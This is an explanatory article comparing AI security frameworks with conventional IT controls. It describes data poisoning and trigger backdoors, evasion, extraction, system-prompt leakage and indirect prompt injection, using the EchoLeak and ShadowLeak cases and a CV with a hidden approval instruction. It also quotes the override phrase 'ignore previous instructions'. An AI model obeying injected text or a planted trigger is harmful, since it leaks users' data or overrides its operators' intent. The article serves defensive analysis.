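# What AI cybersecurity frameworks add to ordinary IT security

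## What are security controls, control catalogues and security by design?

An AI cybersecurity framework is a document that lists ways to attack an artificial intelligence system, measures that protect one, or both. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published many of them in the 2020s. Most consist of an older standard plus additions, because an AI system is still software on a computer in a network, with accounts, passwords and backups, and organisations had standards for protecting those long before chatbots existed. It is hard to judge the additions without knowing what the older standards already contain.

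### Threats, vulnerabilities, risks and controls

Suppose a firm of sixty people keeps its payroll in a file on a shared drive. The file holds everyone's salary and bank account number, and every employee can open and edit it.

If a firm's salary records leak, the firm has lost confidentiality, because people have read what they had no permission to read. If someone replaces a colleague's account number with their own, the firm has lost integrity, which means protection against improper changes and destruction. If a criminal encrypts the drive just before payday and demands a ransom, the firm has lost availability, because nobody can get at the numbers to pay the wages, even though they may still be correct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the reference material in this field, calls these three properties "security objectives" in its *Control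 Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*.

Suppose the criminal begins by sending the staff a link to a false login page. The criminal is the threat. The vulnerability is that any one of sixty accounts can open the payroll file, so one employee's mistake is enough. Risk combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. A weakness that nobody can reach poses little risk, as does a determined attacker who finds no weakness. A control is a measure that lowers the risk. For example, the firm could limit access to the file to the two people who run the payroll, which cuts the number of accounts useful to the criminal from sixty to two. The criminal may still trick one of those two people, and this remaining risk is called the residual risk.

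Controls can be procedures or physical barriers as well as software settings. A rule that a second person phones to confirm any change of bank details is a control, and so is a lock on the server room. An organisation chooses controls to meet its requirements, which are the results that laws, policies or its own business oblige it to achieve, such as keeping employees' data private.

### A catalogue of a thousand controls

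The owner of a single payroll file can devise controls without a catalogue, but a government department with hundreds of systems picks them from one. The standard American catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually cited by its number, SP 800-53. Its 20 families of controls range from Access Control to Supply Chain Risk Management and include staff training, physical protection and contingency planning. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Controls*, a software vendor's guide, gives a total of 1,196 controls, but that figure includes enhancements, which strengthen or extend a base control. There are far fewer base controls; the Access Control family has 23.

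NIST compares the catalogue to a toolbox. US federal agencies must use it for their information systems, and anyone else may use it. It changes slowly. The August 2025 release added one control and two enhancements.

The firm's payroll fix appears in the catalogue in general form as AC-6, Least Privilege. On the page it looks roughly like this:

| Part | Content for AC-6 |
|---|---|
| Control statement | Allow "only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" that their assigned tasks need |
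| Discussion | The principle holds for system processes as well as people, and for developing a system as well as operating it |
| Related controls | Twelve, including account management (AC-2) and separation of duties (AC-5) |
| Enhancements | Ten, including a regular review of users' privileges, AC-6(7), and a log of the use of privileged functions, AC-6(9) |

Many controls and enhancements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under AC-6(7), an organisation chooses which roles' privileges to review and how often. Sometimes a higher authority fills in the blanks. FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for government use, does this in its *Access Control*, which defines the security functions under AC-6(1) as "all functions not publicly accessible". Without such an authority, two organisations can both report that they have AC-6(7) in place while one reviews privileges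 every month and the other every five years. NIST warns anyone who relies on another party's controls not to assume that the same identifier means the same protection.

No organisation uses the whole catalogue. To choose, it first rates the harm that a loss of each security objective would do: low if the harm is limited, moderate if serious, high if severe or catastrophic. The level of the system is the highest of the three ratings:

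level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A payroll system rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability is therefore a moderate system. NIST uses the highest rating because a compromise of one objective usually affects the others. NIST has preselected a set of controls, called a baseline, for each level. AC-6 is in the moderate baseline with six of its enhancements and in the high baseline with seven, but it is not in the low baseline. Three enhancements are in no baseline, including AC-6(8), which prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than the person who started it.

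An organisation starts from a baseline and tailors it. It drops controls that do not apply, replaces those that are impractical, adds controls for its own risks and records its reasons. It may have to add many, because the baselines do not address malicious insiders or long campaigns by capable attackers. When a whole class of systems needs the same changes, a community can write them down once as an overlay.

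Systems can share some controls. An organisation can use one central login service or one guarded building to protect many systems, and a new system inherits that protection. An AI system moved into a well-run data centre therefore gets part of its security from the controls already there, provided the inherited settings suit it.

### A management system and a list of outcomes

ISO/IEC 27001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, starts with the management system, meaning the procedures by which an organisation runs its security. The organisation sets a scope, assesses its risks, decides what to do about them, assigns responsibilities, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls. The organisation compares its own controls with this list and must explain in writing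 which of the listed controls it applies and why it leaves out the others.

An independent body can audit the management system and certify that it meets the standard, but only within the declared scope. A company could certify its head office and leave out the laboratory where it trains its models. NIST publishes a mapping between SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 but cautions that the entries do not always match one to one.

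The third general reference is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, a voluntary list of outcomes. NIST groups them under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The functions are divided into 22 categories, such as data security and incident analysis, and each category contains individual outcomes. One outcome under Protect is that access permissions follow least privilege. Each organisation chooses how to achieve this, and AC-6 is one way. Because the CSF leaves out methods, it is short enough for managers to read, but it doesn't specify what engineers should configure.

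*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), explains what the CSF outcomes mean for AI. At the time, NIST was also preparing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems.

### What it means to follow a framework

The meaning of a company's claim to follow a framework depends a good deal on what kind of document the framework is. A risk list, such as the Top 10 for large language model applications from the software security foundation OWASP, names things that can go wrong. Such lists usually include advice, but a company can't comply with a list of risks. A control catalogue offers measures to select from, so the claim means little until the company discloses which ones it selected and how it filled in the details the catalogue leaves open. A claim to follow a management system standard is about the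 company's procedures, and a certificate can support it.

A law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce, and lawmakers often specify those duties by referring to one of the other documents. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a government circular make SP 800-53 binding on federal agencies, but it is only advice for a private bank unless another rule or a contract makes it binding.

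Security documents can use mandatory wording without being legally binding. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the whole code is voluntary, so the requirements apply only to those who choose to adopt it.

### Some terms from AI

In November 2023 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and partner agencies abroad published guidelines on secure AI development. The guidelines use "AI" to mean only machine learning, which is software with a component, called the model, that recognises patterns in data without a person having programmed the rules. The model learns from examples called training data. For a spam filter, these might be a million emails, each labelled as spam or not spam.

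Training adjusts a model's weights, which are numbers, until its outputs are good enough. A large language model has billions of weights. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads code, so inspecting them reveals little about how the model will respond to a particular input.

The spam filter is predictive AI: its output is a category, a score or a forecast. Generative AI produces new text, images or code. The large language models behind chatbots belong here, and they learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, which needs no labels. (The UK government defines training by reference to labelled data, which fits the filter better than the chatbot.)

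A prompt is the input that directs a model's response, often a question or an instruction. The organisation that runs a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about tone and rules.

Suppose the sixty-person firm wants a chatbot that answers questions about its internal policies. It can use retrieval, in which software searches the firm's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Or it can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of the firm's own examples, which changes the weights. The choice matters for security because the firm can still set permissions on documents in a folder, but it has no comparable way to stop some users from seeing part of what a fine-tuned model has learned.

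An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, for instance by searching a mailbox or editing a file. In AC-6's terms, an agent is a process acting on behalf of a user, so the 2020 wording of least privilege already covers it. It is less clear whether anyone can work out in advance which privileges an agent's task will need.

### Security by design

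The idea that security should be part of a system's design dates back to at least 1970. That year, a task force of the US Defense Science Board described security controls as "a system design problem" in a passage of the Ware Report that NIST reprints in SP 800-53. The task force added that software safeguards would not be enough without physical, personnel and administrative ones.

Security by design, as the term is now used, also makes the maker responsible for a product's security. The maker decides on security measures while planning the product, instead of leaving customers to add protection after release. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the UK National Cyber Security Centre, with partners in other countries, set out this approach in principles for software in general. Under these principles, makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes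 and be open about their products, and their leadership should treat security as a top business priority.

The 2023 guidelines apply these principles to AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that people who use an AI component, including companies that build it into their own products, typically cannot see enough of it to judge its risks. The provider is better placed to judge them, so it should make the most secure setting the default and, ideally, the only option. It should also supply audit logs at no extra charge. Where it cannot remove a risk, it should inform users further down the supply chain and advise them on safe use. The agencies acknowledge that this takes significant resources, but expect it to prevent costly redesigns later.

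At the design stage, the provider decides whether the task needs AI at all and whether to train a model or use someone else's. If the model can trigger actions such as changing files, the provider restricts which ones.

The UK government built on these guidelines in its code of January 2025, an addendum to its code for ordinary software. It planned to turn the new code into a standard through the European standards body ETSI. The second of the code's 13 principles, "Design your AI system for security as well as functionality and performance", is nearly identical to a heading in the 2023 guidelines. Under this principle, an organisation documents the business need and the security risks before deciding to create an AI system. It also applies least privilege by granting the system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires.

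The code defines roles more exactly. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys it. One company can be both. The code also extends the life cycle to the disposal of models and data. In the government's consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, which is evidence that interested parties found it acceptable, not that it works.

The government acknowledges in the code that security by design has limits, and that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls. Developers must tell system operators about any threats that the developers cannot resolve. The government argues for a separate code because it regards some risks to AI as distinct from those of other software. These include data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts harmful examples into the training data, and indirect prompt injection, in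 which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read.

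## Which attacks on AI systems do ordinary controls miss, and why?

Ordinary security controls seem to fit five kinds of attack on AI systems but only partly cover them. These are data poisoning; indirect prompt injection; evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong; extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to obtain the training data or the model itself; and tampering with models or components from a supplier. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of such attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how all five work but leaves attacks on the surrounding servers and networks to traditional cybersecurity.

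### Data poisoning

Anyone who can get emails into a spam filter's training data can influence what it learns. Researchers showed in 2008 that spam padded with words from legitimate mail could teach a filter to block legitimate mail. This damage soon shows up in the accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the attacker's examples teach the model to misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The developer's tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

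Attackers have also tried poisoning outside the laboratory, on products that kept retraining on whatever the public sent them. Around 2016, they sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours.

The ordinary control against data poisoning is integrity protection. An organisation restricts who may edit the training files and records a cryptographic hash of each one, a short string that changes if the file does. The hashes reveal edits made after the organisation approved the data. They also help against one way of poisoning web data. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace its pages. If the publisher supplied hashes of the original pages, the downloader can detect the swap. But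 if a page was already harmful when the publisher compiled the list, its hash will match and the check will miss it.

An article contributed to The Hacker News by a commercial partner argues that integrity controls detect unauthorised changes, whereas training is an authorised process. Data scientists are supposed to feed data to models, so a model can learn from a bad source without anyone breaking in. The article is marketing, but its argument is sound, although it applies more narrowly than the article suggests, only to data that the organisation itself chose to collect. If an attacker breaks into the data store and edits the files, that change is unauthorised and the usual controls apply.

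An attacker who plants documents on the open web still has to plant enough of them. Researchers used to state the necessary amount as a percentage of the training data, and one earlier study assumed 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more documents to reach the same percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Its researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and each one's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document paired a trigger with gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text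 otherwise.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore tiny:

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

At the older figure of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length. The group measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably degraded text, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

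Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The group fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on data that taught it to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

Eight months earlier, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI had written in *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) that poisoning a training database "requires significant effort from the attacker", because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient. That now looks too optimistic about the number of documents needed, since one person can publish 250 web pages. But the pages still have to get past the developer's data filters, and the backdoor has to survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and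 colleagues didn't test either step, though in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also studied simple behaviours, so it's an open question whether 250 documents could teach a model something more useful to a criminal than gibberish.

### Evasion

An evasion attack leaves the training alone. The attacker alters an input until the model puts it in the wrong category, while a person would often still recognise it. If f(x) is the category that the model assigns to an input x, the attacker is looking for a change δ such that

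f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δ small

Researchers have fooled a road sign classifier with black and white stickers, and a face recognition system with printed spectacle frames that made it mistake the wearer for someone else.

Input validation, SI-10 in NIST's catalogue, does not catch the altered image. A validation check might confirm that an upload is an image, in a permitted format and below a certain size, all of which is true of the altered image. To reject it, the check would have to work out what the picture really shows, which is the task the organisation bought the model for.

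Patching doesn't help much either, because a misclassification comes from the learned weights as a whole, not from faulty lines of code that a programmer can correct. Training a model to resist altered inputs usually makes it somewhat less accurate on normal ones.

Limiting queries slows an attacker's search, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. An attacker can also prepare the input on a substitute model and use it on the real target, since inputs that fool one model often fool another.

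The best real case in Vassilev and colleagues' report involves a commercial detector of phishing pages, the false login pages that criminals use to collect passwords. The detector sent low-confidence cases to human analysts. Researchers reviewed 4,600 of these and found 100 that criminals had altered to deceive the detector. They had done this by cropping, masking and blurring, without using any mathematics.

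The figure of 100 out of 4,600 is not a success rate, because the sampled pages had reached a human analyst. The safeguard behind the model therefore had a chance to work, and any page that fooled the detector completely would not have been in the sample.

A larger number comes from the identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020 by people trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. This figure also counts attempts, not necessarily successes. Some of these people wore masks or held up photographs of someone else, which could also fool a tired clerk. Ordinary fraud checks, such as comparing a claim with employment records, remain useful against them.

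### Extraction

Encryption and file permissions keep outsiders from reading the training data or copying the weights. Extraction attacks bypass both controls because the attacker only sends queries, which the system is designed to answer.

Language models memorise some of their training text, and a model given the opening of a memorised passage may continue it word for word. Researchers recovered fragments of New York Times articles this way, starting from a single sentence. Vassilev and colleagues also report that certain models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attached an address to the wrong person. An attacker who already knows more can extract more, and larger models are more likely to reproduce text exactly.

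An attacker can learn something even when the model reproduces nothing. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures the model's error on an example, so the loss tends to be lower for examples that the model has already seen. In a simple form of what researchers call membership inference, the attacker guesses that a record x was in the training data if

loss(x) < τ

where the threshold τ is the average loss on training examples. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a rare disease, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis.

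The sixty-person firm would have this problem if it fine-tuned a chatbot on its payroll file. Least privilege would still limit the file to the two people who run the payroll, and the access log would show that nobody else had opened it. But anyone allowed to use the chatbot could ask about a colleague's salary and might get an answer. Traditional data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing text for sensitive material, might not stop this either. According to The Hacker News, it finds recognisable patterns, such as card numbers, but can miss confidential information in ordinary prose.

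System prompts can also leak. For some combinations of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts. Some companies treat their system prompts as trade secrets, and a careless company might include a password in one.

Attacks that extract the model itself have gotten less far. Researchers have used queries to derive one layer of some commercial language models, a small part of each, and the size of an internal layer, which the companies had not disclosed. Other researchers have shown that queries cannot recover an exact copy of a model, and that recovering even a functionally equivalent copy in general takes too much computation to be practical. A thief who wants the whole model would do better to steal the files, and ordinary controls apply in full to that kind of theft.

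### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. The applicant has no account on the recruiter's system and did not break into it. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre.

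Mixing data with commands is also at the root of buffer overflows and SQL injection, two of the best-known software weaknesses, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as their name, the visitor can type part of a command instead. Input validation catches much of this because names rarely resemble SQL commands. Parameterised queries go further by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

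A language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved document as a single run of text, with no separate channel for data, and predicts the next token from all of it. Validation cannot tell commands from data by their form, because an injected instruction is a normal English sentence. An organisation could block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword it.

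David C accepts that prompt injection and SQL injection look alike but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can remove the confusion in conventional software, but David C doubts that they can ever fully do so in a language model. He advises organisations that can't accept the remaining risk to consider whether they should use a language model at all. Even with a fix, SQL injection took a long time to fade. People first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010.

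Least privilege still limits what an injected instruction can achieve. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the party whose text it is currently processing. An assistant reading an email from a stranger would then have no access to internal files. This would make it less useful, since people want an email assistant partly to look things up in those files while answering strangers.

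EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how several safeguards can fail together. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could get confidential data out of it by sending the employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. It was enough that they later asked Copilot a question and that Copilot retrieved the email while answering. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the failures and match them to controls in SP 800-53:

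| Safeguard | How it failed | Matching controls |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that detects injected instructions | The email resembled a normal business request | Input validation (SI-10), spam protection (SI-8) |
| Separation of outside and internal content | Copilot combined the outsider's email with internal material | Least privilege (AC-6) |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | The filter missed one way of writing a link | Information flow enforcement (AC-4), boundary protection (SC-7) |
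| A list of approved sites from which an answer may load images | A Microsoft service on the list could pass requests on to other sites | Information flow enforcement (AC-4), boundary protection (SC-7) |

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public in June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak was shown in a test, and Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

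The 2020 catalogue has a control for every row of the table, so it addresses the subject at least in part. The last two rows describe fairly conventional web security failures. Either correcting the link filter or removing the service from the list of approved sites could have kept the data from leaving, even after the injection had worked.

The top two rows are harder. No classifier can recognise every harmful request written in polite business English. Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so a conventional least-privilege review would have found nothing wrong. The problem was that Copilot used those permissions while a stranger's text was in the prompt.

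The customer may not see the leak. In a similar flaw called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send out what it found. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's browser and computers might have shown no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

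These flaws matter more as models gain tools. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 taxonomy on 9 November. The draft focuses on attacks on agents, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

### Tampered models and components

Many organisations download a model that someone else has trained, together with the software libraries to run it. An attacker who controls or has broken into a supplier can tamper with either, by inserting malicious code or by training a backdoor into the model's weights.

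Ordinary supply chain controls, the SR family in NIST's catalogue, deal mainly with code. An organisation assesses the supplier and keeps a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. It can also scan files for known weaknesses and check digital signatures. Some of these checks carry over to models. ANSSI, for instance, recommends secure file formats for models and an integrity check before loading.

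A backdoor in the weights gets past these checks. The file contains numbers with or without the backdoor, so a scanner for vulnerable code has nothing to match. A digital signature confirms who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, so it is still valid if the supplier trained the backdoor in or unknowingly used poisoned data. Further training by the customer may not remove the backdoor either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training. They conclude that scanning can manage some supply chain risks, but that detecting poisoned models requires new methods.

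The real cases are more conventional. In December 2024, attackers broke into the build process of Ultralytics, a popular AI library, and added malicious code after the developers had reviewed the library but before they published it. Users who installed the library also installed a cryptocurrency miner. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, leaked 2,349 credentials for GitHub, cloud and AI services. The code used AI coding assistants on the victims' machines to search for secrets.

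The two cases The Hacker News cites are weak evidence that existing frameworks fail to cover AI. The Ultralytics attackers tampered with a software package, and could have done the same to one unrelated to AI. Nx isn't an AI component, although the attackers' use of the victims' own AI assistants was new. Neither attack involved altered weights. The evidence for backdoors in weights consists of experiments.

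### Stolen passwords, exposed databases and unpatched servers

One argument against treating AI security as a separate field is that an attacker may need to know little about AI. Someone with an administrator's stolen password can copy the weights, read users' conversations and rewrite the system prompt. If a company leaves a database of chat logs open to the internet, outsiders can read them however well the model resists prompt injection. An intruder can exploit an unpatched server whether it runs a chatbot or payroll software. Ordinary controls such as multi-factor authentication, access restrictions and timely software updates address all of these problems.

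ANSSI and agencies from 18 other countries write that AI systems face the same threats as any other information system, and that existing cyber hygiene remains "widely effective". The first of their main risk scenarios is an attacker who exploits common technical, organisational or human weaknesses to compromise the infrastructure that hosts the AI system. The next scenarios involve suppliers, connections to other systems (where they mention indirect prompt injection), human failures and, last, poisoned training data. But the agencies accept that some risks are specific to AI, particularly because of the central role of data.

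Many of those who advise NIST also prefer to build on what exists. NIST's January 2026 request for views on securing AI agents (Federal Register, 2026) notes that organisations already draw on least privilege and zero trust, in which a system verifies every request, even from inside the network. It also lists novel measures, such as ranking some instructions above others. NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) draws a first lesson from them, which is to extend the existing regime instead of building a new one. This view about policy doesn't show how often each kind of attack succeeds, and some commenters presumably have an interest in avoiding a second set of requirements.

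Neither camp backs its broader claim with a count of breaches by cause. The Hacker News article asserts that organisations which fully met the main frameworks still suffered breaches, but it cites no audit of any affected organisation. ANSSI calls an attack on hosting infrastructure "plausible and critical" but doesn't say how often such attacks occur. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes conventional attacks by design, so it can't settle the disagreement. The two positions are also more compatible than they sound, because ordinary controls could prevent most breaches of AI products and still give an organisation no way to find 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens.

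## How do frameworks sort AI cyber risks into categories?

Frameworks can sort AI cyber risks by what the attacker does, such as data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection. They can also sort them by what the attacker wants, how far an attack has progressed or which part of the system it hits. One event can therefore have several correct labels, and the label an organisation picks affects who deals with it.

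### Goals and life-cycle stages

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes an attack by five properties: the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge of the system. In the case of the spam filter that learns from poisoned emails, the system is predictive, the attack happens during training, and the goal is to make the filter give wrong answers. The attacker must be able to get emails into the training data but may know nothing about the model's weights.

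The index of the 2025 edition uses only the system type and, for the most part, the goal:

| Group | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Three kinds of poisoning; inputs that make a model slow or costly to run | Data poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion; five kinds of poisoning | Three kinds of poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
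| Privacy | Model extraction; three ways to learn about the training data | Nine attacks, including prompt extraction and both forms of prompt injection |
| Misuse | None | Direct prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

The first three groups are close to the integrity, availability and confidentiality of ordinary security. Misuse, added for generative AI, covers attackers who get past a model's defences to make it produce output that could harm other people. Supply chain differs from the other four groups because it is a route into a system, and an attacker who uses it could have any of their goals. NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI omits supply chain attacks because they are not a violation specific to a model, according to a blog post by the network equipment maker Cisco.

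The generative half of the index has 20 entries but only 13 different attacks. Direct prompt injection appears under four headings and indirect prompt injection under three. The repetition is reasonable, since hidden instructions can stall an assistant, falsify its answer or make it leak a file. But anyone who wants to count incidents by NIST group must decide what each attacker wanted, which the victim may not know.

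The November 2026 draft keeps the five properties and, as NIST announced, adds a separate index of attacks on agents. The 2025 edition's section on agents was less than a page long.

### A ranked list of weaknesses

In August, OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks for software built on large language models.

| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | What it covers |
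|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data leaving through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Untrustworthy models and components |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Harmful training data, including data for fine-tuning |
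| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that run up costs or exhaust the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that a person or an agent acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of the system prompt, tool descriptions and other hidden text |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the numerical index that retrieval searches |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Software that uses the model's output without checking it |

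The list has no single sorting principle. Prompt injection is a technique, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design mistake that makes the other two more harmful. Misinformation can occur without an attacker. The overlap between categories makes statistics harder to compile, but it matters less to a developer who only wants to know what to check.

For the 2026 ranking, OWASP combined a vote among practitioners with 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security software vendor, gives the weights:

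ranking = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incident data

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident data alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare or victims seldom reported them. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products, and a company whose own chatbot obeys a hidden instruction has little reason to file an entry. So many of the records that OWASP calls incidents are probably weaknesses that someone found, whether or not anyone exploited them. Invicti goes too far in concluding that low counts mean the defences are working.

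Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. It came seventh overall because the vote made up three quarters of the score. A rank on this list mainly reflects expert opinion and is a poor guide to how often a problem occurs.

### The attacker's steps and the system's parts

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary networks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) notes that ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, follows the same structure of tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one point in the attack, and a technique is a way to achieve it. ATLAS uses ATT&CK's names for tactics including reconnaissance, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation,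 exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. It adds tactics for gaining access to a model and for preparing an attack on it.

An analyst can use ATLAS to describe an attack as a sequence of steps and look for the step where a defender could have stopped it. Huwyler objects that ATLAS largely excludes failures without malicious intent, such as a model that loses accuracy because the world has changed since it was trained.

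Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes a risk map that starts from a diagram that divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. In 2025 Google gave the map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, which now develops it as the CoSAI Risk Map. The risks on the map include data poisoning, theft of the model's files, prompt injection, insecure model output and "rogue actions", meaning harmful actions by a model that can use tools.

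The map marks where each risk enters the system, where it becomes visible and where a control can reduce it. These can be three different places. For instance, poisoned examples enter with the training data, but the damage appears in the model's answers. The map also separates controls for organisations that create models from controls for those that use them, so a company that buys its model can see which risks it has to raise with the supplier.

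### Security and safety in one scheme

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) think each existing framework covers only part of the problem, so their *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* combines a list of attacks with a list of harmful content. The attack list has 19 objectives, such as goal hijacking and supply chain compromise, divided into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The content list has 25 categories, including hate speech, malware and unauthorised medical advice.

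The argument for combining the two lists is that attackers combine them too. Someone might use prompt injection to make a company's chatbot produce hate speech, which is both a security failure and a content failure. A tester can take a technique from the first list and try it against every category in the second.

Cisco files each technique under one objective, whereas NIST repeats an attack under every goal it can serve. Cisco's list is cleaner, but some of its placements are strange. For example, it puts detection evasion under supply chain compromise, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that evasion can help with nearly all the other objectives.

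They also rate their framework and others on seven dimensions, including supply chain, multi-agent systems and content safety. Their framework gets a "Yes" on all seven, while ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP list get one each. This result isn't surprising, since the same people designed the framework and chose the dimensions. OWASP's "No" for attacks through media other than text is already out of date, because its 2026 list covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video.

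### EchoLeak under each scheme

EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, fits into all five schemes. The table lists the teams that would probably act first in a large company, but the frameworks do not prescribe them.

| Scheme | Place of EchoLeak | Team likely to act | Control that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | Data protection | Keep confidential data out of reach while the model reads outside text |
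| OWASP list | Prompt injection (1) or improper output handling (10) | Application developers | Restrict what the model may do, or check its output before displaying it |
| MITRE ATLAS | A sequence from injected instructions to exfiltration | Security monitoring | Detect or block the outgoing request |
| SAIF and CoSAI | Prompt injection, leading to disclosure of sensitive data | Owner of the model or application | Validate what goes into the model and what comes out |
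| Cisco | Goal hijacking, with data theft as a further objective | Security testers | Test similar injections; Cisco has yet to map controls fully |

Even within the OWASP list, the choice of category affects what developers fix. DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities*, a security firm's guide, uses EchoLeak as an example of prompt injection, the top entry. Developers who follow that label will restrict what Copilot may do with a stranger's email. But EchoLeak sent the data out through an image that the browser loaded automatically, which the list's 2026 edition covers under improper output handling, the last entry.

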